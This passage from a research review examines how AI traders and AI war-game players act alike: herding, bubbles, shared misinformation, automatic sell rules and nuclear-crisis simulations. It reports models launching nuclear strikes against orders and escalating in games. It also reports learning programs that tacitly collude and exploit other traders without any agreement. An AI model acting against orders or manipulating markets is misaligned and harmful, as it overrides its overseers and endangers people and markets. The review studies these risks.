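| Followed their signal for both colours | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed it for one colour, passed on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade for either colour | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Passed for either colour | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

In economics, a cascade occurs when a player does the same thing whatever her signal. The models produced far fewer cascades than the professionals, and none of the models' cascades followed the majority. The AI figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. When news was certain, Meta's Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%.

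Some of this independence was a mistake. In nearly two thirds of decisions, the models' written reasoning used only the signal and its accuracy, not other players' actions. One model saw blue and bought at a price of 15.52, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. But four earlier sales had pushed the price down, and given the evidence from those sales, the asset was worth about 7. With uncertain news, herding would have been profitable in 37% of the decisions, but the models never herded.

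Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the models when theory favours following the crowd. With uncertain news, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. Herding paid in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because each player who joined the crowd made the trading record more one-sided for the next. So an instruction can largely remove the models' default reluctance to herd, and a trading firm has a motive to remove it. A firm would have to use cruder means, because nobody in a real market knows for certain when following the crowd will pay.

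Using green for good news and red for bad barely changed the results. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, although the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 began to herd, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved as before. A crisis can also reverse the meaning of a signal. High interest rates normally attract savers to a bank, but in a panic they may mean that the bank is desperate for cash.

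All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The colour test suggests that some of the flaws diminish as models improve. The game also leaves out much of what moves real markets, since each player makes only one trade, of a single unit, and cannot run out of money.

### Bubbles

Players in that game had little room to inflate a price, because a computer set it by a formula that assumed sensible trading. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used an older laboratory market in which expectations themselves make the price. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they come. The asset pays 3 a round and cash earns 5%, so it is worth 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. The price in each round is

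price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, and each earns 93% of the maximum reward for a forecast that is far from the true value. The price is pulled back towards 60 only weakly, and people who play this game often produce bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues ran the experiment with 15 language models, among them OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value of 60, for at least three rounds. When all six participants were copies of one model, the outcome depended on the model. Some weak models produced no bubbles, but they did not reason their way to 60. Some of the most advanced models settled on 60, and others produced bubbles much like human players.

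Saxena and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found AI traders make fewer bubbles than people, including Henning and colleagues (2025) and Muntoni (2025), which used older models, and Wang and colleagues (2025), which found that newer reasoning models trade on fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues suspect that those markets were calm because the experiments lacked variety. When they mixed different models in one market, identical set-ups gave a steady price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. A minority of bubble-prone participants was sometimes enough to cause bubbles.

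Capable models did not reliably stabilize a mixed market, because participants were rewarded for predicting the price, regardless of what the asset was worth. Even if a model can calculate that the asset is worth 60, it earns more by forecasting the trend when others are chasing it, and its forecast then helps push the price up. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the other participants would do, which raised both its profits and the market's volatility. This is another example of strategic complementarity, in a market with no panic or outside shock.

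Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had 14 language models trade shares in an auction, whereas Saxena and colleagues' market involves no buying or selling. Most markets contained 20 copies of one model. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and each share was worth 14 throughout. The models sold winners and held on to losers, as human investors do, and they expected recent price rises to continue. When a bubble formed, they wrote openly in their reasoning about riding it.

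The AI models followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors do. Surveys find only a weak link between what investors expect and how they invest, because of inertia, trading costs and inattention. The AI models therefore provide less of the damping that slow humans provide in the model of a run.

Ouyang and Sui also shrank bubbles by prompting the models to avoid particular biases, and enlarged them by encouraging the same biases. They suggest that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails". That might work for a known bias, but the required text would be in every firm's prompts, so any mistake in it would reach every trader at once.

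These bubble experiments are also easier than a crisis because the instructions gave the models the dividend and the interest rate, so they could find the right price by dividing the dividend by the interest rate. In a real panic, traders usually disagree about what an asset is worth.

### Similar models and shared inputs

A bubble shows that traders moved together but not why. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's trades over five tries per scenario, removed the part of each trade explained by the price gap, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

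Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals. A pair's average ability and whether its models shared a developer together explained 47% of the variation in similarity when ability was measured by chatbot ratings, and 58% when it was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself. A market of strong models from rival companies may therefore be less varied than its number of suppliers would imply.

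As a result, averaging over more models can reduce the variance of the group's errors only from 0.021, the variance of the leftover part of a single model's trades, to 0.010. The ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so by the effective-number formula, a crowd of such models of any size is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

There are two reasons to treat the figure with care. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the statistical tests rest on less independent data than the number of pairs suggests. The leftovers are also not all errors. If two good models both sell a little when analysts become pessimistic, that may be a sensible response to the evidence, but it still counts as correlation.

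Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The models saw a slightly noisy estimate of this value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, kept the price within 1.3 of the true value on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded more cautiously and left an average gap of 2.1.

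This result shows that similar traders with good information correct a price well. It cannot show whether too many of them would overshoot, because the simulated price moves with the net orders divided by the number of traders. Doubling the number of traders therefore does not double their combined effect, and aggregate gain cannot build up as it did when eight relief agencies all answered the same shortage.

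Next, the researchers had each AI trader read eight false comments every round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and urging traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did in a market of purely random traders. When the comments were mixed and harmless, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false comments, that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

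This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that better models create riskier systems. The comparison of strong and weak models came from the 64 scenarios, while the market runs used copies of a single model, which would act alike whatever their ability. Three models are also too few to show that more capable ones are easier to mislead. The market runs do show that one false story, given to everyone, can make AI traders destabilise the market instead of steadying it.

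These findings are consistent with Hansen and Lee's, because the studies measured different things. Hansen and Lee tested whether traders herd, and gave each player a separate signal. Ross and colleagues tested whether traders' decisions resemble one another, and in the misinformation runs they gave everyone the same text. Ten traders who all follow one news feed will be wrong together, like the ten agencies that relied on one model, while ten with independent signals seldom will. Both groups would get a perfect score on Hansen and Lee's measure, because no trader in either group imitates another.

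Their data contain an example. In one round, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that faced a blue signal at a price of 30 passed, because it calculated that the asset was worth exactly 30. The models made the same calculation, with the same omission, without copying one another.

Traders' reluctance to herd therefore protects a market only to the extent that they hold separate information. When they share a source, this reluctance can even do harm, because a trader who ignores what others are doing will not notice a few better-informed people trading the other way.

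### Sales set off by rules

Similar opinions among AI traders are only one source of danger. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI advisers manage the savings of many households. Each adviser forms a view on 20 large American shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. The advisers are sets of rules, not language models, but Kohli matched the similarity of their views to measurements on real models, including the 0.48 implied by Ross and colleagues' work.

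Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an adviser's view comes from the client's own circumstances and the rest from the underlying model. Two clients of one provider share all of the model's part, and clients of different providers share 48% of it. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, so two clients picked at random would have the same provider about 66% of the time. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

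0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and the whole population behaves like about two independent investors. Even an endless number of tiny providers would raise this only to 3.5.

In the simulation, market-wide crashes did not get worse as the number of providers fell. An adviser who likes one share usually buys it by selling another, so similar views crowd clients into the same few shares without making them sell the market as a whole. A market-wide sell-off requires the advisers to cut their risk at the same time, and automatic rules cause them to do so. Half of the advisers sell when measured volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15%.

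Kohli compared these AI advisers with an older kind of automated service, a robo-adviser with identical views that reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Kohli measured the five-day market fall caused by the advisers' own trading that is exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. This fall was 1.4% when AI advisers held 5% of the market. Across the different market shares, it was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with AI advisers as with the robo-adviser. The ratio at a 5% share, 1.82 plus or minus 0.79, is a rough estimate because it rests on three runs.

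The staggered review dates largely explain the gap. The robo-adviser reviews about one client in 21 each day, so the market has partly absorbed the earlier sales before the later ones go through. By contrast, the AI advisers all check the same volatility figure on the same day. An ordinary program following the same rules without AI would do just as much damage, so Kohli's ratio measures the effect of checking every client daily and trading immediately.

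Another assumption limits how far prices fall in the simulated crashes. Kohli assumes the price moves with the square root of the sales the market has yet to absorb, so four times the selling moves the price only twice as far. Researchers have found this pattern for large orders in real markets. When Kohli instead made the price move in proportion to sales and gave every adviser the risk rules, raising the advisers' share of the market from 5% to 20% increased the worst-case fall from 3.1% to 10.5%.

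Kohli also replayed real episodes, adding the advisers' trades to the actual daily returns. With advisers holding 10% of the market, the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell 39.7%, deepened by about 8.6 percentage points. The 1998 crash deepened by 2.5 points. The slower decline of 2008 ended 1.5 points less deep, because the advisers sold early and bought back before the bottom. The 2020 figure may well be too high. Real investors who target volatility were already selling in 2020, so the historical prices include some of the selling that the simulation adds. The simulation also leaves out investors who buy because prices have fallen too far, and instead assumes that the market recovers from each sale at a steady rate.

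The comparison of remedies may be the most useful part of the work, since each remedy ran against the same simulated clients and price history.

| Measure | Change in the worst-case five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% (no measurable effect) |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | +6% |
| Heavy random noise added to each adviser's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
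| Capping the advisers' combined trading in a rush | −35% |
| Giving advisers different thresholds and risk settings | −52% |
| Spread trades, a trading cap and varied settings together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it cut the fall by 59–70% in 14 variations on the model's assumptions. It also reduced the extra fall in the 2020 replay from 8.6 to 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. Which measure works depends on the rule that triggers the sales. For advisers who react to volatility, varied settings cut the worst-case fall by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19% because it cannot change the volatility they all see. For advisers who react to losses, slower trading cut the worst-case fall by 34%, and varied settings made no clear difference.

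Diversifying providers helped when a single provider went wrong. Kohli fed false pessimism to the clients of one provider for five days. The market's largest fall was 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% when it served 10%. Diversity gave no protection if the false story reached every provider, which agrees with Ross and colleagues' runs on shared misinformation.

Ordinary market statistics would give a supervisor little warning of this. The simulated index had an annual volatility of 19.5% without AI advisers and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Kohli built a better indicator from the advisers' total daily trading, market volatility and the effect of sales on prices. It explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case falls across 80 simulated economies reserved for testing, while the concentration of providers explained none. Trading platforms could supply the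 advisers' total without revealing any client's trades.

All these results come from a simulation by one independent researcher, Kohli, who assumed how many advisers follow each rule and has released the code. The ranking of the remedies looks more reliable than the size of any crash. But the remedies reduce a danger that, in the simulation, comes from automatic rules. If real AI advisers mostly sold because their models' assessments of shares in general had all worsened, the case for diverse providers would be stronger.

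### Learning to exploit other traders

Kohli's advisers react to the market without trying to influence it. Dou and Goldstein, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, study AI speculators that learn both to react to the market and to influence it. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of simulations. The speculators use Q-learning, not language models. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each action in each situation. It tries actions, updates the table with the results, and experiments less as its estimates improve.

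The earlier simulations gave the speculators private information about an asset's value. Competing speculators trade aggressively on such information and reduce each other's profits, whereas a cartel would trade less aggressively and earn more. Without any means of communicating, the programs came close to the cartel's result when there was either little or a lot of random trading in the market, but not when there was a moderate amount. When there was little, each program had learned that an aggressive trade would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, the programs had given up aggressive trades after bad luck with them early on. In both cases, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

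The later work added planning, so a program could anticipate how today's trades would change tomorrow's market. It also added positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. After good news, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The positive-feedback investors followed, and the programs sold to them as the price fell.

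Such a scheme is hard to sustain. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the rest, and if the bubble never grows, there is little to punish a defector with. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems through rules triggered by the price, provided that positive-feedback trading was strong. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the basic insight to earlier work by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who showed that rational speculators may amplify the moves of investors who chase prices. Dou and Goldstein extend this by showing that programs can find the strategy by trial and error, with no agreement for a regulator to discover.

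This matters for Kohli's advisers, which act as positive-feedback investors because their rules make them sell after falls. Kohli acknowledges that the simulation leaves out traders who anticipate these sales and could either cushion a fall or profit from getting ahead of it. Dou and Goldstein's programs did the latter. One group of machines might therefore profit from another group's predictable safety rules.

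Goldstein argues that results from AI agents carry over to real markets better than results from human volunteers, because the programs cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of the programs, but real markets differ from the laboratory. A trading firm would have to pay for every failed experiment while its opponents changed their own strategies.

An interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which AI programs acted as investors deciding whether to pull their money out early. Q-learning programs moved together and often settled on the wrong action, such as all leaving at once. Language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but their behaviour as a group was harder to predict. A finding about AI traders may therefore reverse with a different type of AI, even in the same market.

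### The central banks' experiment

The studies differ in their software, their markets and their definition of acting alike, so none of them can show how much each of these factors contributes to a given result. A joint project of the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) could help separate them. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will place asset managers that follow fixed rules and others run by language models in the same simulated market and compare how they divide their money between investments. The central banks want to see how language models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and under what conditions their decisions become more or less correlated.

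The BIS launched the project on 4 June 2026. Its project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results.

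## War games and experiments on military decision aids

Nuclear crises are too rare for researchers to learn much from history alone, so they also use war games, in which players take the roles of states in an invented crisis and choose their moves turn by turn. Researchers now let language models play these roles. Governments, however, are more likely to use such models as advisers than as commanders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The harm from a bad recommendation therefore also depends on how readily people accept it, which separate experiments measure.

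### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had far more soldiers. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.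 Eight were concessions. A nuclear threat or strike had a 5–15% chance of going further than the leader had chosen, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

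| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened cities or went further | Games in which it launched an all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | one, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | two, both by accident |

Opponents lowered their own level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after only 18% of actual strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 7% of choices.

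The rules explain part of this. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted as no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, and using a nuclear weapon gave later threats more weight. The scoring created strategic complementarity, because each side's escalation increased what the other lost by holding back. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they saw how territory had shifted after each turn. The game tracked territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. Payne calls the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but a player who only wanted to win under these rules would also have avoided them.

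GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude threatened cities about as readily with or without a deadline.

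In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled its opponents, much as correlations measured in quiet markets can mislead a regulator.

Three of the games also offer evidence on monoculture, because both sides ran on the same model. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7, while the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed calm for 40 turns. Sharing a model therefore had no consistent effect, although each pairing played only once, and in different scenarios.

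The game had no human players, so nobody knows how people would have played under the same scoring. Payne contrasts the models' conduct with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but leaders in that period would have had to live with the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

### Calmer answers from similar models

Other studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2 and its rivals in different settings and found much milder behaviour. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with student groups at American universities. The students had taken part in four exercises, on the Middle East, US-China tension over Taiwan, the Arctic and Greenland, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or an organisation. In every round it made one economic, one security and one diplomatic choice, each from three to six options that the instructors had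 graded by severity. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

In the first round, the models picked the same option as the students in 25–54% of 63 decisions, depending on the model. In the second round, they matched the students in 16–33% of 45 decisions, which is about what random picking from three to six options would produce (17–33%). The models agreed with the students most on the wildfire and least on the Arctic.

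All six models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too and ended up in the middle of the range. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, but these justifications are a poor guide to how forceful the action is. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described its tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

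The comparison with students is flawed because the published prompt asks one model to choose for every country and to give both rounds in a single reply. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but a model answering this prompt could not. That alone might explain why agreement fell. The prompt's design also means that the study provides little evidence about how models respond to one another, which matters most for coupling.

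Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models without any interaction. Two scholars of international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

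GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's, where it used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up, with its repeated provocations, deadlines and scoring.

An earlier experiment by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Models could negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate, and in more than 700 decisions they escalated once. When the scenario framed the choice as avoiding losses, they took more risk, but mostly by matching the opponent's move instead of negotiating.

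### What earlier games found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published before language models were in wide use, describes a war game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. An exploratory game like this can suggest a mechanism, but measuring its effect would require the same players to also face slower systems.

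In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations in simulated cyberattacks and invasions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at the start, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the scenario's wording, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

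Newer models have repeated some of this behavior. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and again found catastrophic actions nobody had asked for. Better reasoning did not prevent these actions, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. Newer models also remain sensitive to wording.

Jensen and colleagues' test also showed the unpredictability that Rivera and colleagues saw. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

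If five governments put the same question to a model whose answers vary this much, they will not all receive the same bad advice. But the advice each one receives depends on chance, and a rival cannot predict it. An operator could set the software to give the same answer every time, but that would hide the variation from the user and bring back the risk that all five make the same mistake.

Results from newer models have overturned the earlier finding about opponents. In Payne's games, the models described one another accurately, judging Claude opportunistic and Gemini erratic. Claude's forecasts were usually close to what its opponent did, but they failed when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. It is still unsettled whether models are more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive, but in the later study the students' aggression fell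 within the models' range, and students are not national security experts.

### People who receive the advice

A recommendation matters only if someone acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, would lead people to act on a model's errors, while excessive distrust would lead them to ignore good advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether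 the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Reliance on AI was highest among people with moderate knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with an index that combined a short quiz, programming and other experience with AI, and general familiarity. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. They attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little are impressed but unaware of where it fails, and people who know a lot check its answers. The effect is modest, at most nine percentage points.

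People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, but the description hardly affected people with little trust. More skilled people relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect score in the practice rounds changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong.

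These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is not always a mistake. The average participant identified 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested tool.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore concentrated on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice, so the chance of switching when the advice was wrong was about twice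 those figures. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill and attitudes estimates that chance at 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The cadets also responded more sensibly to evidence of the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same under both descriptions.

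It is less clear why the cadets did better. They scored much higher on the knowledge index, but in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice and the index did not. The difference may come from military training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison looks unreliable. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. So it must include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer when the AI confirmed it would count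 as having rejected the advice.

The result on wrong advice matters more for correlated error. Suppose 100 operators use one system and it misidentifies an aircraft. About eight would switch to the wrong answer if they behaved like the cadets, and about 18 if they behaved like the civilians. The rest would keep their own judgement, so human review would stop most of the error from spreading. Review can do this only when the operators see enough to judge for themselves. If they see only the system's summary, their errors will be correlated too.

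Neither experiment measured how long people took to decide. People changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and better-hidden features, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from haste. Commanders want to know how many more mistakes their staff will make if a tool cuts the time for a decision from an hour to a minute. Answering that requires an experiment that varies only the time allowed and records errors with and without the tool.

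### From the game to a crisis

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect sound reasoning about real policy, since the advice to China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

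Payne's prompts were much stronger. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, the briefing said that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini attacked on the fourth turn. This is weak evidence that a model would start a nuclear war unprompted, but it shows the danger of an alarming briefing. Real intelligence reports can also warn of an imminent attack, and if several governments' tools used the same mistaken report, they might all favour force at the same time.

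The models may also be role-playing. Payne's profiles describe a young, Harvard-educated president and a cunning, unpredictable party leader, and the Cold War histories and thrillers in a model's training data contain many versions of that story. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, whichever side they played. That shows the profiles did not dictate the outcome, but the models could still have been role-playing, each in a different way.

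None of the players faced real consequences for their decisions. The models were not defending real cities, the students were playing as part of a class, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of how well they did. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. People who face no consequences may take more risks or check advice less carefully.

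Payne's states also have no bureaucracy. One model acts for the whole government, with no generals to object, no allies to consult and no officials who might delay an order. During the Cuban missile crisis, the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers ran for 43 hours. Such meetings are slow, but they give people a chance to catch one another's mistakes. A game that leaves them out lacks much of the slack whose loss it might be expected to study.

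A fixed menu of options can also remove slack. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no option to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When they reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. An adviser who can recommend waiting might be more useful in a crisis than one who must pick a level of force.

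### Whether any game varied speed

None of the three studies of models from 2026 changed how fast the players could act while keeping everything else the same. Payne's comes closest, but each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines included an expected first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline mattered.

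A deadline measured in turns is different from speed because it limits how many moves remain, not how long a player has to think about each one. It also gives the players a last turn, after which the other side can no longer retaliate, so a losing player has little reason not to gamble. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit. Real crises have deadlines too, such as an ultimatum that expires, but the other side can still respond afterwards.

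A cleaner test would give human teams the same crisis with either ten minutes or two hours for each move. Another could delay one side's reports by a turn, since the models of overcorrection suggest that acting quickly on old information is especially dangerous. Payne has published the code for the nuclear game, so other researchers could at least run each scenario with and without its deadline.

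## Records of market crashes and bank runs

Unlike players in a war game, traders and depositors have real money at stake. Exchanges and banks record their orders and transfers, so financial crises are among the best-documented cases of many institutions reacting quickly to one another. The records show what each trader did but seldom why, because trading firms keep their programs secret.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

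Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of their summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its price normally moves with the price of SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares and itself trades like a share.

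Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index had fallen about 2.5%, and the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, as protection against a fall in the shares it owns. |
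| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency firms, whose computers trade constantly and hold each position only briefly, buy many of the first contracts and end up holding about 3,300. |
| 2:41–2:44 | These firms sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-mini falls about 3%, and so does SPY. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Orders to buy E-minis shrink to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price drops another 1.7%. |
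| 2:45:28 | The CME's software halts E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares collapse and recover. |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |

The fall spread to the stock market through arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis, which had become cheap, while selling SPY or the shares in the index. This eased the selling pressure in Chicago but passed it on to stocks, and SPY fell by more than 6%.

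The worst damage to individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of securities had fallen together. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market.

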